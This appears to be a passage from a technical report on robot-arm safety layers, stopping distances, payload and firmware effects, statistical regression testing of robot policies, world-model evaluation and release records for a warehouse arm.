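Safety layers that cause fewer interruptions tend to rely on more equipment. On their real robot, Parma and colleagues used a camera and software that locates 18 points on a person's body. Changing the lens or retraining the body tracker in such a layer changes the protection it provides, but neither change would affect the warehouse arm's floor scanner.

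### Harms outside the layer's limits

Most safety layers limit speed, position, force or distance from people, which leaves several ways to hurt someone.

| Harm | Do these limits prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The moving arm hits someone who walks up to it | Yes, if the stop starts early enough |
| The arm reaches out over the aisle | Yes, with a monitored position limit |
| The gripper presses a hand against a shelf | Partly, because injury also depends on the gripper's shape |
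| A box falls | No, and a sudden stop can cause it |
| The gripper touches someone with a hot or sharp object | No, because slow contact can also burn or cut |
| The policy carries out the wrong action slowly | No |
| A balancing robot stops and falls over | No, because the stop causes the fall |

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) is the part of the industrial-robot standard that covers complete installations. Its introduction contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. A safety layer that measures only speed and distance responds the same way to both. The standard also excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. If the warehouse's customer starts shipping drain cleaner, the integrator will need an analysis that goes beyond this standard.

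Slow mistakes are harder to define in advance. A robot that gently pushes a metal object into a power socket may stay within every speed and force limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that a dependable controller cannot determine whether a goal is appropriate. The safety layer can therefore fail to contain a change that weakens a policy's refusals.

Stopping is usually safe for an arm bolted to the floor because its brakes hold it in place, but it may stop while holding a box over someone. In trials by Fogliazza and colleagues, the most dangerous stops were those that required people to reset the whole work cell, and most emergency stops followed harmless interactions.

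A humanoid has no such resting position. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) studied a work cell with a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when a person breaks them. The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride, and the robot may be walking towards the curtain. The study therefore bases the required distance between the robot and the curtain on the slowest measured stop, and doesn't present this bound as certified. A new balancing policy could make the bound wrong, so the safety layer isn't really independent of the policy.

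The right fallback also depends on the situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian because its software misjudged the situation and pulled over instead of staying still. A humanoid in mid-stride, however, may need to keep moving to avoid falling on someone.

### The separation distance

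In 2016 ISO published formulas for the distance at which a stop has to start, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new documents and found that the formulas are now in Annex L of the 2025 standard, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow it. The required distance is:

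separation = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The values in the table are invented, except for the walking speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 m/s as the speed to assume when the person's speed isn't measured.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_h | Person's speed towards the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| v_r | Robot's speed towards the person | 1.0 m/s |
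| T_r | Reaction time, until braking starts | 0.10 s |
| T_s | Stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill | 0.30 s |
| S_s | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.04 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.02 m |

The person covers 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 m before the robot stops. The robot covers 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10 m before it starts to brake and another 0.15 m while braking. The last three terms bring the total to 1.15 m. The distance calculated earlier for the warehouse scanner was shorter because it was measured from the edge of the arm's reach, which the arm could not move past.

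Small changes in the robot have a large effect on the result:

| Change | Calculation | Added distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction takes 0.05 s longer | (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.05 | 0.13 m |
| Heavier payload adds 0.10 s of stopping time and 0.05 m of stopping distance | 1.6 × 0.10 + 0.05 | 0.21 m |
| Both | 0.13 + 0.21 | 0.34 m |

With both changes, the safety layer should keep 1.49 m between the robot and the person. If nobody updates the settings, it will still begin stopping the robot at 1.15 m.

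An update to the layer's software can lengthen its reaction time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the reaction time must include the slowest execution of the safety software and the interval between sensor readings. If dust keeps triggering the warehouse scanner, a technician might set it to wait for one more scan before it reports a person. That would prevent the false alarms, but the robot would also start to stop later when a person is there.

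A published stopping time can be too short for the conditions in which an arm works. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) takes a stopping time of 0.15 s from the datasheet of the UR5, a small Universal Robots arm, but that figure is for medium speed. The warehouse arm took 0.45 s when fully stretched and loaded. If its integrator had used 0.15 s, the scanner setting would have been 0.48 m too short, which is the distance a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers in the missing 0.30 s. The paper also assumes that people approach at 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. At 1.6 m/s they would cover twice the distance before the arm stopped.

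*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives example settings for a robot with a top speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 5 cm. An arm that braked evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 0.1 s would travel 25 cm. The settings are consistent only if something limits the arm to about 1 m/s, so an integrator needs to know whether a stopping distance is a measurement or a limit that the controller enforces.

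### Payload and tool changes

A heavier load takes longer to stop because it adds inertia about the joint, which grows with the load's mass and with the square of its distance from the joint. Suppose an arm and its load have an inertia of 12 kg·m² about the base, the gripper is 1 m out, and the motor can brake with 40 N·m of torque. The gripper slows at 40 ÷ 12 = 3.3 m/s², so from 1.0 m/s it stops in 0.30 s and travels 0.15 m.

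If the customer switches to boxes that are 4 kg heavier, the inertia rises to 16 kg·m² and the braking deceleration falls to 2.5 m/s², so the gripper takes 0.40 s to stop and travels 0.20 m. This payload change, listed in the table above, adds 0.21 m to the required separation. At a reach of 2 m, the same extra 4 kg would add four times as much inertia.

A layer that sets a speed limit from the person's distance relies on the same kind of assumption. The conventional layer in Parma's experiments was set on the assumption that the arm could brake at 2.5 m/s², react in 0.15 s and stop 25 cm from the person. When someone 1.5 m away walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, these settings allow it to approach at about 1.0 m/s. If a heavier load reduced the real braking to 2.0 m/s² and nobody changed the setting, the arm would stop about 4 cm from the person.

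The size of what the robot carries also matters. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* calculates the space a robot may sweep through while stopping, including the tool and anything attached to it. Gripping a long box by one end can put the nearest hard corner half a metre closer to the aisle, even when the arm's joints are in their usual positions.

Some robots may touch people at low speed, and for those the layer limits contact force. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how to turn a force limit into a speed limit, by treating the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

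speed limit = F ÷ √(k × m), where 1 ÷ m = 1 ÷ m_robot + 1 ÷ m_person

F is the highest permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The two masses are effective masses, meaning how heavy the robot and the body part each act at the point of contact. With a force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg for the person, a robot with an empty gripper and an effective mass of 15 kg may move at up to 0.54 m/s. Adding a 5 kg box lowers the speed limit to 0.48 m/s. If the arm carries the box at the old speed, the contact force reaches about 310 N.

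Tool shape can matter more than mass, because pressure is force divided by area. A padded gripper pressing with 100 N over 10 cm² exerts 10 N/cm². A hard edge pressing with the same force over 1 cm² exerts 100 N/cm², but a force monitor in the joints gives the same reading for both. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions and requires integrators to measure both in applications that permit contact.

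A wrong payload setting can hide a collision. Many arms estimate contact force by comparing the actual load on their joints with the load expected from the arm's own weight and the declared payload. If an arm lowers an undeclared 5 kg box onto someone's hand, the hand's upward push partly cancels the box's 49 N weight in that estimate. An arm set to stop at 100 N would therefore not stop until the force on the hand reached 149 N. Declaring a box that isn't there hides part of a downward push and causes false alarms when something pushes up.

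The payload also changes during normal work because the gripper is empty half the time. The safety layer's stopping figures have to cover the heaviest and longest load, and someone has to check that the payload setting changes when the arm picks up or releases a box.

### Firmware changes

In most protective stops, the motors slow the arm in a controlled way, and the safety controller then cuts the power or monitors the standstill. In others, the power goes off at once and mechanical brakes alone stop the arm. Changing the firmware in the joints can affect both kinds of stop, even if the safety controller's program stays the same.

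Suppose the robot maker lowers the maximum motor torque by a quarter to make the gearboxes last longer. The arm with an inertia of 12 kg·m² now has 30 N·m for braking instead of 40. It slows at 2.5 m/s², just as it did with 4 kg of extra load, and needs the same extra 0.21 m of separation. Nobody would notice during ordinary picking, which rarely needs full braking.

Brake timing matters when the power goes off. If an update closes the mechanical brakes 0.05 s later and the arm keeps moving at 1.0 m/s during that delay, the required separation grows by 0.13 m. An arm that moves vertically can also drop before the brakes close. In free fall it would drop about 1 cm in 0.05 s and 11 cm in 0.15 s, which is enough to trap a hand under the gripper.

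Lower controller gains can let the arm run past its stopping point and swing back. Higher gains make it press harder against an obstacle before a force limit trips, and can cause vibration when the arm carries a heavy load. The integrator therefore has to watch the whole stop, including any movement after the arm first appears still.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard calls for a checksum on the settings of safety functions. This helps detect an edited scanner distance. But a firmware update may increase the distance the arm needs to stop without changing the scanner distance or its checksum.

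For this reason, a short physical test is worthwhile after any firmware update that could affect braking, including one preinstalled in a replacement joint. The technician runs the fenced arm at its speed limit, fully extended and with its heaviest load, and triggers a stop. Ten repeats in each direction would take less than an hour. If the longest stopping time or distance exceeds the value used to set the scanner, the arm stays out of service until someone recalculates the zone.

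### A shield that scored well by stopping the robot

The shield built by Qin and colleagues shows how misleading a count of violations can be. It was ordinary software in a simulator, not a certified safety controller, and it checked every action against limits on speed, position and a quantity labelled "force" in its settings. Qin and colleagues ran 50 trials of each of six tasks with the shield on and 50 with it off. A script injected unsafe commands, such as moves that were too fast or headed out of the workspace.

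| Tasks | Reduction in violations | Actions discarded by the keep-out rule | Success, shield off | Success, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with one arm | 98.2% to 100% | 97.9% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One with two arms | 34.9% | 75.1% | 2% | 0% |

Most of the reduction came from a rule meant to keep the gripper out of a forbidden square. The square was 10 cm wide, and the software added an 8 cm margin on every side, making it 26 cm wide. It lay in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. Whenever the gripper was inside, the shield replaced the entire action with zeros, so the arm could not move back out.

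In an earlier version, the program that ran the tests also never passed the gripper's real position to the shield, which used zero instead. Zero lay inside the forbidden square, so the shield would have blocked every action wherever the arm was. Qin and colleagues corrected this for the trials in the table, but the badly placed square alone was enough to keep the arm from moving.

The discarded actions are much better evidence than the success rates that the shield prevented useful work. On the five single-arm tasks, the robot never succeeded even without the shield, partly because untrained policies controlled it in four of them. On the two-arm task, it succeeded in only one of 50 trials (2%) without the shield, and the absence of that one success with the shield could be due to chance.

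In the two-arm task, the shield tracked only one arm, and 3,973 violations got through. Its force limit was really another speed limit, because it applied to a number calculated from the commanded movement rather than a measured contact force.

If the team had counted only violations, it would have approved this shield for the single-arm tasks. Qin and colleagues suggest two simple checks that would have caught the faults. One confirms that the shield allows a movement known to be good, and the other confirms that the position the shield receives matches the robot's real one. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging hardware safeguards and monitors by interactive tests, in which the robot's actions affect what happens next.

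A warehouse team could run a policy known to work, with the safety layer on and then, behind a fence, with it off. The team would count safe successes, unsafe trials and interventions in both conditions, then send a padded dummy towards the arm to check that the layer stops the arm in time. The dummy test is needed because a layer that never intervenes would also do well on completed picks.

### Policy changes that the layer contains

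A useful test is to imagine the worst policy the robot could run, one that sends the most dangerous commands the safety layer's limits allow while the gripper holds the heaviest load it can lift. If this policy could not hurt anyone, the layer is sufficient for any retraining, because safety doesn't depend on the weights. Otherwise, the layer is sufficient only for the harms it rules out.

The warehouse arm passes this test for collisions with people who walk up to it, provided the integrator measured its stopping performance at full speed, reach and load. It fails for falling and thrown boxes because no setting limits where a box goes after the gripper releases it.

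| Policy change | Is the layer sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Retraining or lower precision, with the same boxes and the same grip | For collisions, yes |
| The policy starts to lift two 5 kg boxes at once | No: with the 2 kg gripper, the load is 12 kg and the arm's rating is 10 kg |
| The policy starts to hold long boxes by one end | Only if the scanner zone allows for the overhang |
| The policy starts to toss boxes | No |
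| The robot takes on sharp, hot or corrosive goods | No |
| A humanoid gets a new balancing policy | No: its stopping time may change |

In several of these cases, the policy change alters a number that the safety layer depends on. If a policy learns to lift two boxes at once, the payload rises without anyone editing the recorded figure, and the developer may not know the policy can do this. The integrator can prevent some of these changes with limits outside the policy, such as a weight sensor that stops the arm when a load exceeds 5 kg. That sensor then becomes part of the safety layer and needs the same change control as the scanner.

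The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the safety-function view. With a well-measured safety layer on a fixed arm that handles light, harmless goods, the developer does not need to analyse every new set of model weights for collisions. The developer still has to run the policy to find out whether it drops more boxes, holds them differently or does something new with them.

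## How many trials it takes to find a regression

Suppose the old warehouse policy succeeds in 90% of trials and a new version in only 80%. A lucky run of picks could easily hide the difference. The number of trials each version needs is roughly:

trials per version = 6.18 × [p_old × (1 − p_old) + p_new × (1 − p_new)] ÷ (p_old − p_new)²

Here p_old and p_new are the two success rates. The factor 6.18 follows from the team's choice to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has got worse and to aim for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, the team needs 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 155 trials per version.

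| Success falls from 90% to | Trials per version | Robot time for both, at 2 minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 3 hours |
| 80% | 155 | 10 hours |
| 85% | 538 | 36 hours |
| 88% | 3,024 | 202 hours |

Detecting a fall in success rate half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) says that robotics papers usually report 20 to 30 hardware trials per policy. With 25 trials per version, a team would detect a fall from 90% to 80% only about a quarter of the time. Simulation allows far more trials, but small differences are still hard to measure. Sun and colleagues ran 1,800 simulated trials of each policy, and the difference between their model and the best competitor still had a margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points.

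A test that finds no drop in the success rate may have missed one. If both versions really succeed 90% of the time, the team needs about 445 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version is less than 5 percentage points worse.

### Rare harm

Suppose a team runs n trials and sees no harmful event. If the true rate of harm were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the rate:

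upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hundred trials without a harmful event show only that the rate of such events is probably below 3%. At that rate, an arm that makes 2,000 picks a day could still hurt someone or throw a box up to 60 times a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no harmful events, or about 4,700 if there is one. To pass reliably, the robot has to be much safer than the limit. Even a policy that causes harm once in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the limit, would have at least one harmful event in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time.

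Comparing two versions is even harder. To detect harmful events doubling from 1 to 2 in 1,000 trials, the team would need about 18,500 trials of each version. The 155 trials that are enough to detect a ten-point fall in success would probably include no harmful event from either version.

Testers can detect a regression in fewer trials by counting a more common event that tends to precede the harm. If the old policy brings the gripper within 10 cm of a dummy hand in 8% of specially arranged scenes and the new one does so in 16%, about 200 trials per version are enough to detect the change. Close approaches are an early warning, but they don't measure injury, because a new policy might pass close to hands less often and still hit them harder.

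### Running both versions on the same scenes

Much of the variation between trials comes from the scenes, because some, such as a box wedged in a corner, are hard for any policy. If both versions attempt the same scenes, the team can ignore the scenes where the results match and compare only the rest.

Suppose the team runs each version once in every scene, and both versions succeed in 78% of scenes, only the old one succeeds in 12%, only the new one in 2%, and both fail in 8%. The success rates are again 90% and 80%, but the team needs about 85 trials per version instead of 155. Pairing would not reduce the number of trials if the two versions' results in each scene were unrelated.

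Pairing trials also shows how often a change turns a success into a failure, which the average drop in success rate can hide. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) ran 14 robot policies through 8,000 pairs of simulated trials, one with an unexpected change partway through and one without. SmolVLA, a small VLA, had the smallest overall drop in success rate, 11 percentage points. But it succeeded in only 26.1% of the undisturbed trials, and the change turned 56.1% of those successes into failures, the largest share of any policy.

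A robot can produce different results from the same starting conditions. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, reran 100 simulated trials with the same weights and random seed. The total number of successes stayed the same, but 22 individual results changed, so a team testing a change has to repeat any scene whose result flips, even in simulation.

Yu also calculated the effect of running the two versions under different conditions, such as the old policy on Monday in bright light and the new one on Tuesday in dim light. Statistical tests that should rarely approve a version that isn't better then did so in 12% to 50% of cases. More trials on the same two days wouldn't correct this, because the light would favour the same version every time.

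*One Verdict Is Not Enough* tested whether a model could tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. Each of the 506 tests was run under four settings, such as different numbers of video frames, so the study could detect a drop from four correct answers to three, which leaves the majority verdict unchanged. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. After one revision to the testing software, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, but 114 tests got worse while 100 improved. Checking only majority verdicts would have missed 43 of the regressions.

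A robot team can use this method by running each scene under several lighting levels or delays. Changes to the testing software can also affect the results. If someone edits the rule that decides whether a box has landed safely, the team has to retest the old policy before comparing it with the new one.

### Looking at the results early

An ordinary statistical test is designed for results that are checked only once. Hardware trials finish one at a time, so testers may be tempted to check the totals every evening and stop when they look good. Each extra check raises the probability of getting a convincing result by chance.

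Yu simulated 200,000 comparisons between two equally good policies, checking the results after every 100 trials up to 1,200. Using an ordinary paired test at the 5% level led to wrongly promoting the new policy in 16.1% of the comparisons. A team that checks its results this way would approve about three times as many false improvements as the 5% level is meant to allow.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, built one called STEP for trials that either succeed or fail. It works as follows:

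1. The team chooses the acceptable risk of a false result, such as 5%, and the largest number of trials it can afford.
2. Before testing starts, software divides that risk equally among the possible stopping points. It then works out which pairs of success counts are convincing enough to stop at each point.
3. The team runs one trial of each version and looks up the two totals.
4. It stops if the totals favour either version strongly enough. Otherwise it runs another pair.
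5. If it reaches the maximum without an answer, it records the comparison as undecided.

Large differences between policies take few trials to detect. In a towel-folding task on a real robot, one policy succeeded 56% of the time and the other 92%. The sequential test STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each to detect the difference, while the researchers had run 50. Two comparisons with smaller gaps, of 8 and 9 percentage points, were still undecided after 100 trials per condition, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling them would require allowing up to about 500. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, but this doesn't measure the saving over a fixed number of trials.

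In release testing, stopping early saves trials mostly on bad versions. The team finds out in an afternoon if a new policy is much worse than the old one, but if the two are about equally good, the test runs to its trial limit because there is no difference to find.

### Scoring partial progress

A test that records only whether each pick succeeded discards the difference between a policy that drops the box just above the belt and one that never touches it.

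Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test called N-SCORE that accepts any score between 0 and 1. The warehouse team might give 0.25 for gripping the box, 0.5 for lifting it clear, 0.75 for reaching the belt and 1 for setting it down. To look for a regression, the team starts with an evidence value E of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

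new E = E × [1 + k × (old version's score − new version's score)]

The number k, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each result counts. Software may adjust k during testing but must set it before seeing the next result. With k at 0.5, a pair in which the old version scores 1 and the new one scores 0.5 multiplies E by 1.25. If the scores are reversed, E is multiplied by 0.75. The team concludes that the new version is worse when E reaches 20, which would take 14 consecutive pairs like the first.

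The threshold is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, where 5% is the accepted risk of a false alarm. If the new version is no worse on average, E does not tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks it.

The researchers applied the test to Toyota Research Institute's results for five simulated and five real tasks. In simulation, a fixed test used 2,000 trials. STEP would have needed 1,280 and N-SCORE 598, which is 70% fewer than the fixed test. On hardware, the fixed test used 500 trials, while STEP would have needed 376 and N-SCORE 286. Even with partial scores, one simulated task and one real task remained undecided.

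These scores measured progress on the task rather than safety. The team could run a separate N-SCORE test on a safety score, such as the gripper's smallest distance from a dummy. But because that test compares averages, a policy that usually stays further away and occasionally comes much closer could pass it.

### Two experiments with release gates

Qin and colleagues' gate ran 30 simulated trials each of the new version and the version in use. It approved the new version if its average reward, a score for progress on the task, was no more than 10% lower than that of the version in use. To create regressions, the researchers added random noise to the weights three times in each of four training runs. The gate rejected all twelve damaged versions and 22.5% of the sound ones.

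The first result shows that the gate works on large regressions but provides little evidence about small ones. Each damaged version lost between 16% and 36% of its reward, because the researchers had chosen the noise to push it well past the 10% limit. The gate rejected no sound versions in two training runs, but 40% and 50% of them in the others. "Sound" means only that nobody had added noise. Ordinary training can also make a policy worse, as the wide spread between Qin's random seeds suggests.

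They also tried approving every version and rolling back if reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. This rollback detector caught nine of the twelve regressions and raised no false alarms. The three it missed all came from one training run, with drops of 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%. A detector with a 15% threshold will always miss drops this small, and it can act only after the robot has used the bad version.

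The plan for the warehouse arm would also reject many sound versions. Its limit of 6 unsafe trials in 100 equals the old policy's rate, so an unchanged policy would exceed the limit about 39% of the time.

Yu's gate was part of a system in which an AI agent trains, tests and selects robot policies without a person supervising each round. An early version promoted a policy that scored 63% in 100 trials, 8 points higher than the previous best. Over 1,200 trials, that policy averaged 56.5%. Yu calculated that if a team tests 27 equally good candidates and keeps the highest score, that score will be about 10 points too high on average.

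Yu then raised the margin to 12 points. In a study of eight checkpoints from one training run, this cut false promotions to 0.001 per run, compared with 0.005 to 0.021 under the earlier rule. But the stricter rule was poor at finding the best checkpoint. The policies it chose succeeded in 50.0% of trials on tasks not used for selection, compared with 51.8% to 54.4% for the other methods that chose by test score and 60.0% for taking the last checkpoint.

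The training run happened to improve steadily, so the last checkpoint was the best. Yu expects the opposite result when a policy gets worse late in training. Different checkpoints also did best on the selection tasks and on the held-out tasks, and more testing on the selection tasks barely helped.

Both studies used only simulated robots, and neither gate measured harm to people. The studies still show that a gate that rarely approves a bad version may also reject many good ones. If the robot already works safely, rejecting a good version usually only delays an improvement. But if the new version repairs a dangerous fault, keeping the old one in service is a risk, and the team needs a way to restrict or stop the robot while they gather more evidence.

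### When simulation can replace hardware trials

A conventional simulator calculates motion and contact from equations. A world model is a learned alternative that generates the images a robot's cameras would capture after each action. The policy responds to the generated images, so the team can test it without building a detailed simulation of the site.

Researchers usually check a world model by comparing the success rates it predicts for several policies with their real success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between the two as its main measure, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across policies with very different success rates. It ran only 20 real trials per policy, so the real success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

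Agreement between a world model's results and real ones on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to another. Badithela and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 for six general-purpose policies tested by many laboratories, and 0.89 after they fine-tuned a world model for a single towel-folding task. In *DexTouch-WM* (2026), the correlation was 0.65 or 0.84, depending on which data the developers had used to adapt the same world model.

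A world model's settings can also affect test results. World models can run faster if they refine each image in fewer steps. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some world models, when limited to two steps, ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. A team that speeds up its world model between releases could mistake the effect of the faster setting for a change in the robot.

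Even a correct ranking isn't enough to approve a release. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tended to make tasks look easier than they were on the real robot, although the comparison used only five real trials per task and policy. A world model that added ten points to every score would rank policies correctly but could still pass a version that should fail a fixed threshold.

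*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on world models for regression tests. It compares how policies failed in seven world models with how they failed in simulated tasks and on a real humanoid. On a set of two-armed simulated tasks, the predicted shares of planning and execution errors were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The researchers also chose pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped, for example because an object had moved. Regression tests are meant to detect such drops, but the world models showed too small a change in 95.2% of cases.

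Conventional simulators can also give misleading results. The quantised policies, for example, succeeded in simulation but failed on a real arm. The warehouse team should check the simulator or world model with the old policy and with a deliberately damaged one, and should run the damaged policy on the real arm too. If the damaged policy performs almost normally in simulation, a good simulation score for a new policy is weak evidence that it will work on the real arm.

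Simulation is still useful for rejecting bad versions and finding scenes worth testing on hardware. Badithela and colleagues also use it to decide which real comparisons to prioritise, and their method keeps the risk of a wrong ranking within its limit even if the simulation is wrong. For the towel task, the good world model reduced the real trials needed by only 4%, from 204 to 195.

### A regression suite for the warehouse arm

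The warehouse team can combine these methods in one set of tests. The figures are invented, and each count is for one version.

| Part | What it contains | Trials | When the new version fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scenes, simulated | 100 box arrangements, including every past failure | 10 per scene | A large drop in one scene persists after 50 more runs |
| Near-miss scenes, simulated | A dummy hand beside the box, a box near the aisle, two boxes stuck together | 400 | The gripper comes within 10 cm of a dummy more than 48 times |
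| Fault injection, fenced arm | A late action chunk, a shifted camera, an overweight box, an unplugged scanner | 60 per fault | The arm misses a required stop or alarm even once |
| Hardware subset, fenced arm | Ordinary picks, with a padded dummy in some scenes | 400 | More than 36 trials are unsafe |

The team reuses the fixed scenes for every release so that it can compare results scene by scene. It repeats any scene that drops from at least nine successes to five or fewer. It should also add some new arrangements to the suite at every release, because developers gradually tune a policy to scenes they know.

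In the near-miss scenes, the old policy comes within 10 cm of a dummy 8% of the time. An unchanged policy would almost never exceed the limit of 48 close approaches in 400 trials, while one that came close twice as often would exceed it about 98% of the time. The hardware subset also includes some of these scenes, to check that the simulator shows the same close approaches as the hardware.

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to check whether the robot responds as designed. The late chunk should stop the arm, and the shifted camera should trigger the alarm that monitors the painted marks on the conveyor. Whether the pick succeeds doesn't affect the result. Sixty correct responses in a row show that the robot misses fewer than about 5% of such faults. A shield like the one that froze Qin's robots would also pass these tests, so the team needs the ordinary picks to confirm that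 the arm still works.

The hardware subset uses a limit of 36 unsafe trials in 400 instead of the plan's 6 in 100. An unchanged policy, with an unsafe rate of 6%, would fail less than 1% of the time. If the new version doubled that rate to 12%, it would fail about 96% of the time. Smaller regressions would often be missed, since a policy with an unsafe rate of 8% would still pass about four times in five. A team that can't accept that would need to run more trials.

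The two versions take turns on the same scenes. At 400 trials each, this requires 800 picks, or about 27 hours at two minutes per pick. The team can use N-SCORE during the test and stop early if the evidence against the new version becomes strong enough. It can approve the new version only after completing all the trials, so stopping early can't increase the number of bad versions approved.

*One Verdict Is Not Enough* suggests running a small set of tests after every change and the full set on scheduled releases. For the warehouse arm, the small set might be 20 fixed scenes, one trial of each fault and 30 real picks. These tests would expose a wrong scaling record within an hour or two but would usually miss a five-point regression.

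Even the full suite can't rule out the rare fault described earlier, one thrown box in 20,000 picks. Ruling it out takes about 60,000 clean picks. Five arms in a staged release would complete these in six days. Until then, a barrier beside those arms would protect people in the aisle from a thrown box.

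## What a release record must identify

If one of the five arms in the staged release throws a box into the aisle, the team has to find out what that arm was running and which other arms share the fault. The model's version number isn't enough, because the cause could also be a new lens, different firmware in one joint or a reworded instruction. A robot's release identity is the full set of versions, settings and hardware facts that identify exactly what was running on it. The team writes these down in the release record.

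### What goes into the record

The record identifies each file by its hash, a short code that a cryptographic hash function computes from the file's contents. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. File names are much less reliable, since a developer can save new weights under an old name.

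A release record must include separate hashes for the weights, the action scaling record, the calibration file and the container, a package that holds a program together with the libraries and settings it runs with. It must also include a dataset lock, which is a frozen list of the recordings used for training, with a hash for each one. It must list the graphics driver and the processor separately because they aren't part of the container and can also change a policy's outputs.

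Hardware such as a lens can't be hashed, so the record relies on serial numbers that a technician scans or types in, and on the dates of physical checks. A serial number identifies the lens but doesn't show whether it has come loose. Yang and colleagues class disclosing and auditing hardware state as requirements that purely digital AI doesn't have.

Software can hash the entries, in a fixed order, into two codes, one for what the fleet shares (weights, program, training data, instruction) and one for the individual arm (cameras, calibration, joints, site). This is more useful than a single code for the whole list, which would always differ between two arms, even with identical software, because their cameras have different serial numbers. Measurements such as latency vary slightly each time, so the hashed list should contain the permitted limit, with the latest measurement stored outside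 the list.

Each arm should also compute its own hashes when it starts. A central database shows what the developer sent out, but an arm that was switched off during an update may still have the old version. The arm should log the time and its release identity at every start and after every change, so that someone can look up what it was running at any given time.

### Comparing two records

The table shows two invented records for the same warehouse arm, a week apart. It shortens each hash to four characters.

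| Item | 1 October | 8 October |
|---|---|---|
| Site and robot | Hall 2, arm 17 | Same |
| Policy weights | 4be1 | Same |
| Program and container | 90ac | Same |
| Action scaling record | c25e | Same |
| Dataset lock | 77d0 | Same |
| Computer and graphics driver | PC-31, driver 12.4 | Same |
| Overhead camera and lens | C-1182, L-0457 | C-1182, L-0733 |
| Wrist camera and lens | C-2051, L-0612 | Same |
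| Calibration file and date | e81d, 12 September | Same |
| Joint firmware | 5.12 in all six joints | 5.14 in joint 4, 5.12 in the rest |
| Control rate | 10 commands a second | Same |
| Latency, 99.9% of responses (limit 300 ms) | 205 ms | 207 ms |
| Payload and tool | 2 kg suction gripper, boxes up to 5 kg | Same |
| Safety settings | Scanner 2.05 m, speed 1.0 m/s, checksum 8C1F | Same |
| Instruction | "Place the box on the belt" | "Place the box on the belt quickly" |
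| Task limits | Closed cardboard boxes only | Same |

A robot arm needs an impact analysis when a technician fits a new overhead lens, a replacement joint arrives with newer firmware, or a supervisor adds a word to the instruction, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

The calibration row is the same in both records, which is a warning sign. The calibration predates the new lens, so any software that uses it may be calculating positions with the wrong focal length. A simple automatic check can catch this by requiring the calibration date to be later than the last camera or lens replacement.

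The release record may be the first place where the lens, firmware and instruction changes appear together. The lens change needs the camera tests, and the firmware change needs a stopping test at full speed, reach and load. The new instruction needs pick trials, including scenes with a dummy hand near the box, because the word "quickly" may change how the arm moves. The team should run the final trials with all three changes in place.

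The arm can make this comparison automatically each time it starts. If its record differs from the last approved one, it stays stopped until someone deals with the difference. A change within the limits of an agreed plan goes straight to the tests in that plan, and any other change goes to an impact analysis. The rise in latency from 205 to 207 ms needs neither the tests nor the analysis because it is within the latency limit.

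A release record is better evidence that something has changed than that nothing has, because it would not show a slipped camera, worn brakes or new lighting. The daily check of the painted marks and a regular stopping test can detect some of these changes, so the record should include their dates and results.

### Checksums, software numbers and signed lists

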